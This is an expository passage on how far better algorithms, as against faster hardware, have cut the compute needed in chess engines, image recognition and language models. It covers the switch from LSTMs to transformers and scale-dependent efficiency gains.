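The largest savings in search come from pruning, or abandoning branches that are unlikely to matter. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites a 1991 estimate that a program had to be six times faster to search one ply deeper. Six is close to the square root of 35, the best that alpha-beta search can do by itself. If better pruning reduced that factor to three, a 12-ply search would need about 4,000 (2¹²) times fewer positions, and a 20-ply search about a million times fewer. The compute-equivalent gain from pruning therefore tends to grow with search depth.

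One such technique is null-move pruning, in which the program imagines that the player to move skips a turn. If a shallow search shows that the player would still be doing so well that the opponent would have avoided the position, the program drops the branch. Unlike alpha-beta, this can occasionally discard a line that matters. Campbell and his colleagues knew about it but left it out of Deep Blue because they thought the evidence for it was too weak. Later programs adopted it and also search less deeply below moves that look unpromising.

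Programs also became better at evaluating positions. Deep Blue's chips recognised about 8,000 features, such as a rook on an open file, and Campbell and colleagues had difficulty setting the relative values of so many. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network", which learns its values from examples. The network's input records which pieces stand on which squares. A move usually changes only a few of these entries, so the program can adjust the first layer's sums instead of recalculating them. This lets an ordinary processor run the network quickly enough to use it throughout a search.

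### Separating hardware from software

Grace found that chess programs had improved by about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, with hardware responsible for roughly half of the gain. She calls the estimates very noisy. For example, in 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rates programs by having them play one another, moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. Ratings rose by 120 points on average. After subtracting estimates for the cores and the operating system, Grace was left with 0 to 30 points for the doubling in speed, whereas chess programmers generally estimate that doubling the speed adds 60.

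A further difficulty is that programmers adapt software to the computers they have, so a modern engine's lead over older ones may be much smaller on a slow machine than on a fast one. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, therefore proposed measuring both how little compute a new engine needs to beat an old engine on old hardware and how much an old engine needs to beat a new one on new hardware. He offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version of the experiment.

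In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to play level with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those eight years, a good PC processor became about eight times faster at running Stockfish, so software contributed about five doublings and hardware about three.

He also tested Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s. To match Stockfish 13 examining 20,000 positions per move, it had to examine 16 million, or 800 times as many. Hardware improved by a factor of about 200 over the same quarter-century. Software therefore contributed nearly ten doublings and hardware nearly eight, which is close to Grace's estimate of roughly half. Counting positions somewhat overstates Stockfish 13's advantage, because its neural network takes more computation to evaluate each one.

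The split of Elo gains between compute and algorithms depends heavily on which is upgraded first. When Rebel and Stockfish both ran at modern speed, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest. Hippke calculated that the new hardware had raised Rebel's rating by only 274 of the 1,215 points separating Rebel on a 1994 PC from Stockfish on a 2020 one. He attributed 23 percent of the progress to compute and 77 percent to algorithms.

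Changing the software first gives a different split. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke put an older version of Stockfish at about 3,000 points on a PC from 1997. If that is roughly right for the earlier PC as well, the better program adds 585 points to Rebel's 2,415 and the faster hardware then adds another 630, so each accounts for about half the gain. The 1997 PC was faster than Rebel's, so even this calculation probably overstates software's share. The two results differ because a better program gains more from extra speed, and there is no correct way to divide that joint gain.

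### Moving the computation into training

Training a neural evaluation takes large amounts of compute before the first game. The early NNUE networks learned from huge numbers of positions that Stockfish had already searched and scored. In effect, they learned to estimate in one step what a search would have found, so every later game benefits from those searches without repeating them.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules and learned by playing itself. For about nine hours, 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips generated its games while a smaller group trained the network on them. One chip would have taken about five years to generate the games. In its matches against Stockfish, AlphaZero needed only four of these chips and examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It won because it was much better at judging positions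 and choosing which lines to explore, which it had learned through training on a scale that no chess player's computer could have supported.

Leela Chess Zero, an open project based on the same method, got its training games from volunteers' home computers. Each game is independent of the others, and the computers only have to send a short record of it over the internet. So training can require vast parallel computation without requiring a single cluster with fast links.

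A third approach plays without search. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's evaluation of every legal move. This is distillation, a method that developers also use to make language models cheaper to run. The best model reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level, but it couldn't fully match Stockfish. Its training data contained about 15 billion evaluations, each from a 50-millisecond search. One processor core would have needed 24 years to produce them.

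Playing without search can also take a lot of computation. The model processes about 80 tokens for each legal move it evaluates. At two operations per parameter per token, choosing among 30 moves takes about 10¹² FLOP. A processor doing one operation per tick at the 2009 phone's clock speed would need about 40 minutes for one move. The network replaces Stockfish's search with a large amount of arithmetic that a parallel chip can do quickly.

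Whether training saves compute overall depends on how much people use the trained network. Training happens once, and copying the network takes almost no compute. If training takes T operations and saves s operations per move, it reduces total compute after T/s moves. Even an enormous T can be worthwhile for a program that millions of people use.

This doesn't undo the result for the 1994 PC, because the version of Stockfish in Hippke's estimate had no neural network. However, its programmers had tested their changes in very large numbers of games on volunteers' computers, which programmers in 1997 couldn't have done. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge gained this way from his experiment, or at least measure its influence, because counting it would exaggerate what human research achieved alone. A 1994 PC could have run the better program, but that doesn't mean anyone could have developed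 it with the computers of the time.

### How far chess can stand for general ability

Deep Blue could only play chess. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* notes that many people still took its victory as a sign of progress towards general AI, because they associated chess with intelligence. Chess has fixed rules, so a program can work out exactly what each move does, and each game ends with a clear result. Programmers can therefore generate unlimited training data and test small improvements automatically. A program meant to run a company or do research has no exact simulator to search in, and its programmers may wait years to find out whether a decision was good.

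One reader of Christiano's post thought chess was a poor sample even of computing problems, because its long, steady progress comes from many small tricks specific to chess. In some other fields, the reader said, a single paper has cut the required compute by many orders of magnitude, and in others almost all the progress has come from hardware. Another reader, who knew Go programs, objected that recent gains in such games come mostly from training neural networks, which the experiment would not measure. Christiano replied that returns to research in several different fields would still be some evidence about neural networks. Grace's survey gives that reply some support. In the fields she studied, which included Go, factoring large numbers and physics simulations, algorithms typically contributed 50 to 100 percent as much to progress as hardware did. But she warns that progress on easily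 measured tasks tends to overstate the progress people care about.

In Hippke's experiments, better software cut the compute needed to play chess at a given level by a factor of about 1.3 a year over 25 years, and 1.5 a year over the last eight. Ho estimates a much faster reduction for language models, by a factor of several each year. So chess is not an extreme example of software progress, though the contrast between a supercomputer and a phone makes it look like one.

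The history of chess also counts against the view that practitioners quickly get close to the most efficient method. Chess programmers in the 1990s had the complete rules, a clear goal and decades of earlier work, yet by Hippke's measure they still used hundreds of times more compute than necessary. Byrnes could answer that his claim is about machine learning, where programmers specify a learning method and leave the details to training, while chess programmers had to discover each trick themselves.

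## Image recognition since AlexNet

Image recognition is a fairer test of Byrnes's claim than chess, because its progress since 2012 has come from machine learning. That progress is usually dated from the victory of a neural network called AlexNet in that year's ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2010 and drew more than fifty institutions (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Programs had to name the main object in a photograph from a list of 1,000 categories, and an answer was correct if the right label was among the program's five best guesses. AlexNet got 15.3 percent wrong, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

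Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, built AlexNet with Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. He trained it on one computer with two NVIDIA graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house, according to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) puts the training compute at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a billionth of the Grok 4 figure. One H100 running at 40 percent of its peak would do that many operations in 20 minutes.

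AlexNet was a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights across an image so it can detect an edge or an eye wherever it appears. Kunihiko Fukushima had published a network of this type 30 years earlier, in the early 1980s, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one with backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust each weight. Yet very few machine learning researchers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all of them did afterwards, according to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public*.

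### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) blames the delay largely on hardware. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. In the 1980s and 1990s, nearly all researchers used general-purpose processors, which fetch data from memory through a single narrow channel. The matrix multiplications in neural networks need a lot of data for simple arithmetic, so these processors trained large networks extremely slowly. Several teams built special chips for neural networks, but too few people bought them to pay for the next version. Ordinary processors also soon caught up with any special design, because the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years (Moore's law).

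The video game market funded the development of a cheap parallel chip, the GPU, and in the 2000s researchers began to use it for neural networks. Hooker reports that in 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and that a year later another team did the same with a handful of GPUs.

If hardware determines which ideas succeed, the success of neural networks on GPUs is weak evidence that recognising objects requires parallel computation, because researchers who own GPUs develop methods that run well on them. Hooker's example of an idea that hardware may have held back is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together. Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google found that its unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for matrix multiplication.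 Hooker doesn't claim that capsule networks would have succeeded on other hardware, and she admits that such counterfactuals are hard to test.

The history of vision research is also some evidence against her suggestion. For decades the hardware favoured serial programs, and most vision researchers wrote programs that suited it. Despite that advantage, their programs lost to a network trained on two gaming cards. This doesn't prove that no good serial method exists, since the older programs had much less data to learn from for most of that time, and few people looked for a serial method after 2012. But Feldman and Ballard's estimate that the brain recognises a face in about 100 steps is further evidence, and vision, at least, probably does suit parallel computation.

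Researchers can also influence the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse*, a 2023 paper on the history of language research, recommends that researchers write algorithms for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available, which would help create a market for them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the opposite worry, that chips tuned to transformers will hold back text diffusion, which produces a passage by refining many words at once. Transformers and text diffusion are both highly parallel, so this lock-in could hide a better parallel method, but it gives no reason to expect a good serial one.

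### Reaching AlexNet's accuracy with less compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, worked out how much less compute later networks needed to do what AlexNet had done. They took public code for well-known image networks, trained most of them from scratch on ImageNet, and noted when each one reached the accuracy of their own copy of AlexNet. That was 79.1 percent with five guesses, a few points below the contest entry, which averaged the predictions of several networks. To get the total compute, they multiplied the operations per image by the 1.28 million images in the set and by the number of passes through the set. These are the networks that held the record for efficiency at some point:

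| Network | Passes through the images | Billions of operations per image | Fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet (2017) | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet (2017) | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

The compute needed to train a network to AlexNet's level fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made chips about 11 times more efficient over the same period (2^3.5). The two gains multiply, so they would have made that training almost 500 times cheaper.

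GoogLeNet used more computation per image than AlexNet but needed far fewer passes through the training images, whereas ShuffleNet saved computation mostly by using less per image. Hernandez and Brown attribute much of the improvement to sparsity, meaning fewer connections between units. They also credit batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers, and residual connections, which let information skip a layer. Hardware influenced even these gains, as in Hooker's lottery. GoogLeNet's designers wanted a sparse network, but they built it from dense grids of numbers because the available chips multiplied those fastest.

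The figure of 44 depends on some debatable choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its designers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30. For every network except AlexNet, Hernandez and Brown also changed how the size of the updates shrank during training, which often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient. Other choices made the gain look smaller. Their copy of AlexNet probably started from better initial weights than the original, and nobody had tuned the later networks to reach such a low accuracy quickly.

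The table also covers only the final training run, so it omits the compute for the automated search that tried many designs to produce EfficientNet.

A second comparison, done as a check, used a harder target, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a network from 2015. The compute needed to reach it fell tenfold in four years, halving every 17 months, so the choice of target made little difference here. The cost in dollars can fall much faster. In a public competition to reach roughly this accuracy as cheaply as possible, entrants cut the cost from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. Much of the saving came from cheaper cloud computing and from leaving the chips idle less often.

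### A faster estimate from published results

Erdil and Besiroglu retrained nothing. They collected the published results of more than 100 image networks and fitted a formula for accuracy, P. Leaving out the random error, it is

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, C is the logarithm of effective compute and D is the logarithm of effective data. For compute,

C = a + b × (year − 2012) + c × log(compute)

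and D has the same form, with the number of training images in place of compute. Here b is the benefit of a year's improvement in methods and c is the benefit of using more compute. Dividing one by the other shows how much compute a year of better methods is worth. With their fitted values of 0.159 for b and 0.154 for c, the compute needed for a given result halves every 12 × ln 2 × c/b months, or about 8. When they refitted the formula many times to random resamples of the data, the average was 9 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25.

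They also estimated how much of the improvement came from algorithms. As in Hippke's work on chess, the answer depends on which factor is upgraded first, so they averaged over every possible order. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, they credit algorithms with 65 percent of the gain in accuracy and compute with 35 percent. Between AlexNet and ViT-e, a huge transformer for images, they credit algorithms with 42 percent, compute with 44 percent and data with 15 percent. They conclude that algorithms and hardware have contributed about equally, with algorithms more important in the early years. But their figure for compute includes bigger budgets as well as better chips, so better chips account for only part of compute's share.

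The two halving times, 16 months and 9, may not conflict, since 16 lies within Erdil and Besiroglu's interval. One explanation they offer for the difference is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. An old method can reach it with modest extra compute, which makes the new method look only modestly better. For a hard target, the old method might need vastly more. But their own estimates suggest that this explains little of the gap. They put the halving time at 7.7 months for a target close to AlexNet's level and at 6.7 months for a much harder one. It drops below a month only at 88 percent accuracy with a single guess, near the best results of the time.

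They also think Hernandez and Brown's retrained networks benefited from newer software libraries, which would hide some progress. But faster libraries shorten a run without reducing the number of operations, and both studies mostly counted operations. A more likely cause of the difference between the studies is that Hernandez and Brown trained nearly all their networks with one standard recipe, so they mainly measured changes in architecture. Erdil and Besiroglu used each network's published accuracy, which also reflects improvements in training over the years.

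Hernandez and Brown's series of results ends in 2019, and Erdil and Besiroglu's ends in 2022. Researchers have since turned to measuring language models in similar ways.

### A 1989 network with the methods of 2022

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, tested how much modern methods would have helped an early network. He rebuilt the one that LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. It had fewer than 10,000 parameters and learned from 7,291 small images. The original training took three days on a workstation, and Karpathy's laptop repeated it in about 90 seconds. The original images seem to be lost, so he made substitutes from MNIST. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits.

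He then replaced the old methods one by one. A modern way of scoring errors made no difference at first (87 mistakes), but the AdamW update rule reduced the mistakes to 72. Shifting the training images by up to a pixel, so that the network saw more variety, reduced them to 43. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and a simpler formula for the units' outputs together reduced them to 32. In all, he cut the errors by about 60 percent.

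Erdil and Besiroglu cite this as a gain without additional compute, but the improved version took 80 passes through the images instead of 23. Karpathy estimated that training would have taken almost 12 days in 1989. The methods of the time were therefore immature in that they got less out of the data than was possible, but the experiment doesn't show that better methods would have saved computation.

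By then Karpathy was running out of ideas that helped. The modern version made 24 mistakes when trained on about seven times as many images. He thought large further gains would require a bigger network, and therefore a bigger computer. Many of the best-known inventions since 1989, including residual connections and batch normalisation, mostly help much larger networks. A small transformer with about the same number of parameters and operations did worse than the old design. Someone who knew everything researchers had learned by 2022 would still have run into the limits of a 1989 workstation, at least on this task.

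Parallel hardware did not speed up the 1989 method as it stood. When Karpathy tried an A100, a powerful data-centre GPU, it trained the network more slowly than his laptop's ordinary processor. The network was tiny and updated its weights after every image, so the GPU had almost nothing to do in parallel. He guessed that processing all the images together would make training about 100 times faster, but that would mean changing the algorithm to suit the GPU.

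### Old tasks and new ones

Hernandez and Brown measure how much the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls over time. Their measurement starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's own improvement over earlier systems. They think AlexNet was a large gain in efficiency, but nobody knows how much compute the earlier systems would have needed to match it. As a rough illustration of how large such gains can be, they suggest that the Atari-playing network DeepMind introduced in 2013 could easily have needed 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo to play Go as well. They therefore think their 44-fold estimate probably understates algorithmic progress.

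Comparing networks by the compute they need to reach a fixed accuracy can make an advance look like a step backwards. VGG-11, a network from 2014, needed about 40 percent more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, but its final accuracy was higher.

The drop in compute needed to reproduce old results also does not mean that new results can be achieved with little compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 25-fold, while the compute used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold. Hernandez and Brown multiply these figures to estimate that effective compute in the largest runs grew 7.5 million-fold, though they call the estimate speculative.

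## From LSTM to transformer: an architecture suited to parallel chips

Language research changed its standard architecture a few years after vision did. Until 2017, most of the leading networks for text were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a design that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. Then Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer, which soon replaced the LSTM almost everywhere. Transformers suit parallel chips much better than LSTMs. Experiments suggest they also need fewer operations, by a factor that grows with the size of the training run. However, they can do fewer steps in a row on each piece of text.

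### One token at a time, or all at once

An LSTM reads a text in order and keeps a running summary of it, a list of numbers called the cell state. At token t it updates the cell state c by the rule

c_t = f_t × c_(t−1) + i_t × g_t

where g_t is new information, and f_t and i_t are numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of the old summary to keep and how much of the new information to add. The network computes all three from the current token and its own output at the previous one. It therefore can't start on the tenth token until it has finished the ninth. In training, the calculation of the corrections runs back along the same chain.

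A transformer has no such chain. It uses attention, in which the network computes three lists of numbers at every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. A pronoun can then draw directly on a name 500 words back, whereas an LSTM would have to keep the name in its summary through 500 updates. In training, the whole text is available from the start, so a chip can do these calculations and predict the next token for every position at once. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) points out a drawback, which is that the work of comparing positions grows with the square of the text's length.

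Suppose a network has 50 layers and a batch contains 500 texts of 2,000 tokens each, a million tokens in all. An LSTM can process one token from each text at a time, or 500 tokens at once, so it needs at least 2,000 sequential steps. A transformer can process all million tokens together, one layer at a time, in 50 steps. Each time a chip fetches a layer's weights, the transformer can apply them to 2,000 times as many tokens, so the chip spends less time waiting for memory. Larger batches would keep the LSTM's chips busier, but only up to the critical batch size.

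A transformer can handle the tokens of a sequence in parallel during training and when processing a prompt. But it generates text one token at a time, as an LSTM does, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

All this affects only how quickly a run finishes. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether transformers also need fewer operations.

### What small experiments found

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better methods had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. Then they replaced its newer components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

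Most of the components made little difference. A newer formula for the units' outputs gave a gain of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding each token's position gave 1.44. Changing where the network rescales its numbers gave 1.87. The AdamW update rule gave 1.67 over a simpler, older rule, and results differed by less than 5 percent between schedules for shrinking the updates.

They also built a "retro" transformer with four components changed back to roughly their 2017 versions. Multiplying the gains from each component gave a predicted 3.55-fold efficiency gain for the modern version, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold. The measured 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM also fell short of the product of the separate gains. They suggest that old parts work badly in a new design. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so replacing parts one by one exaggerates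 the importance of each.

These measurements are also noisy. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many training runs, but comparing individual runs gives 2.7 and 5.9.

Gundlach and colleagues used published results to estimate the gains from improvements they couldn't easily test. They credited the largest gain, about 2-fold, to mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the network's parameters for each token. They estimated that the untested changes together contributed less than 10-fold. At small scale, then, all the improvements together came to less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

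### Why the gain grows with compute

The researchers found most of the missing gain when they varied the size of the training runs. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on web text, and plotted the lowest loss each design reached with a given amount of compute. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 and, according to the fitted curves, would need about 25 times as much to reach 4.4.

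The retro and modern transformers improved at nearly the same rate, as did transformers trained with the old and new update rules. Most changes since 2017 therefore seem to reduce the compute needed by a roughly constant factor, whereas the switch from LSTMs to transformers reduces it by a larger factor as compute grows.

A short derivation shows why. Some loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable, and Gundlach and colleagues put this part at 1.9. Suppose the rest of the loss is A·C^(−a) for an LSTM trained with compute C, and B·C^(−b) for a transformer. The transformer matches the LSTM with compute C/f(C), where f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain, so

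B·(C/f(C))^(−b) = A·C^(−a)

Solving for f(C) gives

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1−a/b)

If the exponents a and b are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with compute. The fitted values are A = 39.7, a = 0.067, B = 86.2 and b = 0.093, which make f(C) proportional to C^0.28, so every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the gain.

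The same formula is sensitive to small errors in the exponents, which are 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. If even that difference is real, the modern version's advantage would nearly double over a millionfold increase in compute.

### The total by 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2023 compute budgets and estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, an adjustment called Chinchilla rebalancing contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes about 2.6.

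Chinchilla rebalancing concerns how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and the amount of training text. Training compute C is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most extra compute to enlarge the model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow at about the same rate. Later studies traced the Kaplan result to very small models, to leaving some parameters out of the count, and to a warm-up period that was too long for small runs.

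At 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's recipe gives a model of about 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens. Hoffmann's scaling law instead recommends about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens, and a run balanced this way would reach the same loss as Kaplan's with less than a third of the compute. The two recipes do about equally well at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so this gain also grows with scale. It requires much more text but no new architecture.

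Together, the transformer and the rebalancing account for close to 90 percent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale so that factors that multiply can be added. This does not make them 90 percent of the useful ideas, because in the fitted curves the gain from an idea grows with the compute budget, even if nobody improves the idea.

The total also depends on which design's compute is held fixed. By the fitted curves, a transformer could match an LSTM trained with 10²² FLOP using about 340 times less compute, but an LSTM would need about 3,250 times more compute to match a transformer trained with 10²² FLOP. The published total of 3,360 is close to the second figure, so it measures how much more compute an old method would need to match a new one trained with a typical 2023 amount. The saving from using the new method to match an LSTM trained with that amount is about a tenth as large.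 The trend for notable models in 2023 was roughly 10²² FLOP, far below the largest runs of that year.

An earlier version of the paper gave higher totals, 6,930 for 2023 and 21,400 for 2025. Much of the 2026 commentary uses those numbers, including Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*.

### Rapid progress or none, depending on the baseline

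When a gain grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the old method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern transformers with mixture of experts, identical except that each is trained with more compute than the last. The series becomes 63 percent more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so its rate of progress against them is zero.

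A high rate of measured progress may therefore come from larger budgets that get more out of one old invention, rather than from researchers finding new methods quickly. A fast rate measured against LSTMs also would not guarantee any improvement over today's models.

Forethought, a research organisation, notes that in the earlier version of the paper the gain was only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with 21,400-fold when compute was allowed to grow. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* spreads the 155-fold gain over 2012 to 2023 and gets about 1.6-fold a year. Most of that gain still came from the transformer. The difference matters for proposals to limit training compute, because a limit would also keep developers from using the larger gains that come with scale.

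### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTM experiments stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls this kind of extrapolation heroic and points out that the relationship between gains and scale could change at larger scales. An LSTM's curve might flatten, which would increase the transformer's advantage, or the transformer's curve might flatten first.

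Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the gap between the two exponents. They kept the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP and made the gap up to 25 percent narrower or wider. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The gain would therefore still be in the hundreds or more if the gap were moderately wrong, but the estimate of 3,360 is imprecise. An earlier version of the paper put it at 6,930, which also suggests imprecision.

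An error of that size is plausible because researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues started from a strong 2017 recipe, tested eight learning rates (the size of each update) at each of 11 model sizes, and checked that a second layer didn't help. Even so, turning off the recipe's dropout reduced a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They acknowledge that further tuning might make LSTMs scale better.

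The experimental setup may also have affected the comparison. The LSTM's corrections reached back only 32 tokens, while the transformer could learn from connections across all 128 tokens of a text. On the other hand, such short texts may have put the transformer at a disadvantage, because attention should help most when the relevant word is far back.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In 2021 Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol found that transformers also improved faster with scale than LSTMs in models of speech sounds. But Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that translation networks of different designs, including one that combined LSTM and transformer parts, improved at similar rates with more data.

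The original transformer experiments, which were on translation, provide a rough check at a larger scale. Sanderson and colleagues estimate from them that the transformer gave a gain of 20 to 50. The smaller of the two original transformers took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, and a competing system with similar results took 7.7 × 10¹⁹, or 23 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues' curves for the retro transformer predict a gain of about 90 at that budget. The comparison is loose, because translation is a different task and the estimate compares the transformer with systems other than plain LSTMs. Still, it supports a large gain at budgets more than ten times those of the LSTM experiments, though perhaps a smaller one than the curves imply.

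Gundlach and colleagues also held the data fixed, so they couldn't measure gains from better text. Ho thinks better data and scale dependence both matter. He notes that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains that depend on scale.

The experiments also left out many recent methods. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists some used in the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, such as predicting several tokens at once and compressing what attention has to store. The gain from mixture of experts may also be underestimated. Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The studies disagree on the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute. If either is right,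 even more of the total depends on scale.

### Which improvements need large runs

Sanderson and colleagues divide improvements into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which do little or even harm in small runs and pay off in large ones. They tested several on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 and 110 million parameters. These are the compute-equivalent gains they measured, where a number below 1 means the change made training less efficient:

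| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Layer normalisation rescales the numbers inside the network. Rotary encoding, which Gundlach and colleagues also tested, is the newer way of marking positions. FlashAttention calculates the same attention in blocks to reduce memory traffic. Multi-query attention shares keys and values to save memory, and sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones.

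Sanderson and colleagues classify the first three changes as compute-independent and the last two as compute-dependent, but their results support this only weakly. When the model roughly doubled in size, the combined gain from the supposedly independent changes fell by almost half, and the supposedly dependent changes merely caught up with the baseline. Because the two sizes are so close, the table shows only that every effect shrank in the larger model. The runs were also short, at 50,000 updates, whereas training the full-size model to completion takes about 600,000.

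FlashAttention alone gave almost no compute-equivalent gain, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 because the chip spent less time waiting for memory.

Sanderson and colleagues attribute the transformer's growing advantage mainly to parallel processing, which lets a transformer make better use of the available compute. Parallel processing explains why companies could train large transformers in a reasonable time, but not why transformers need fewer operations than LSTMs, since an idle chip adds nothing to the FLOP count. A likelier reason is that attention gives the network direct access to every earlier token, while an LSTM has to compress the whole text into a summary of fixed size.

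Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the most valuable improvements take a lot of compute to discover as well as to use. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s.

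The transformer's history supports Davidson on this point. One H100 running at 40 percent of its peak could do the 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations used to train the smaller original model in a little over two hours. The transformer's advantage was clear at that size, although getting the full benefit took far larger runs. A design that does worse than its predecessor at small scale would be much harder to find through small runs.

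### What parallel training gives up

A transformer can process a whole text at once because no position has to wait for another to finish the same layer. The longest chain of dependent steps in one pass therefore depends on the number of layers and not on the length of the text, whereas an LSTM's chain grows with every token.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve, in one pass, only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit with a fixed number of layers of simple gates can solve these problems even as the input gets longer, provided the number of gates doesn't grow too fast. They suggested that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits.

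One example is tracking the order of five cups through a long series of shuffles. An LSTM can store the current order and update it after each shuffle. Most complexity theorists believe this problem lies outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve it in one pass for every number of shuffles.

Bringing back a running summary doesn't necessarily remove the limit. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) studied state-space models such as Mamba, newer networks that keep a summary but update it simply enough for chips to process many positions at once. They proved that common versions have the same limit as transformers, because the simple updates that allow parallel training also keep the summary from tracking the cups.

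The limit is less severe in practice than it sounds. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that the number of layers needed for tasks like tracking the cups grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so doubling the list requires a constant number of extra layers. A network with dozens of layers could therefore handle long lists. But the proofs only cover what a network could do with the right weights, and training may not find those weights.

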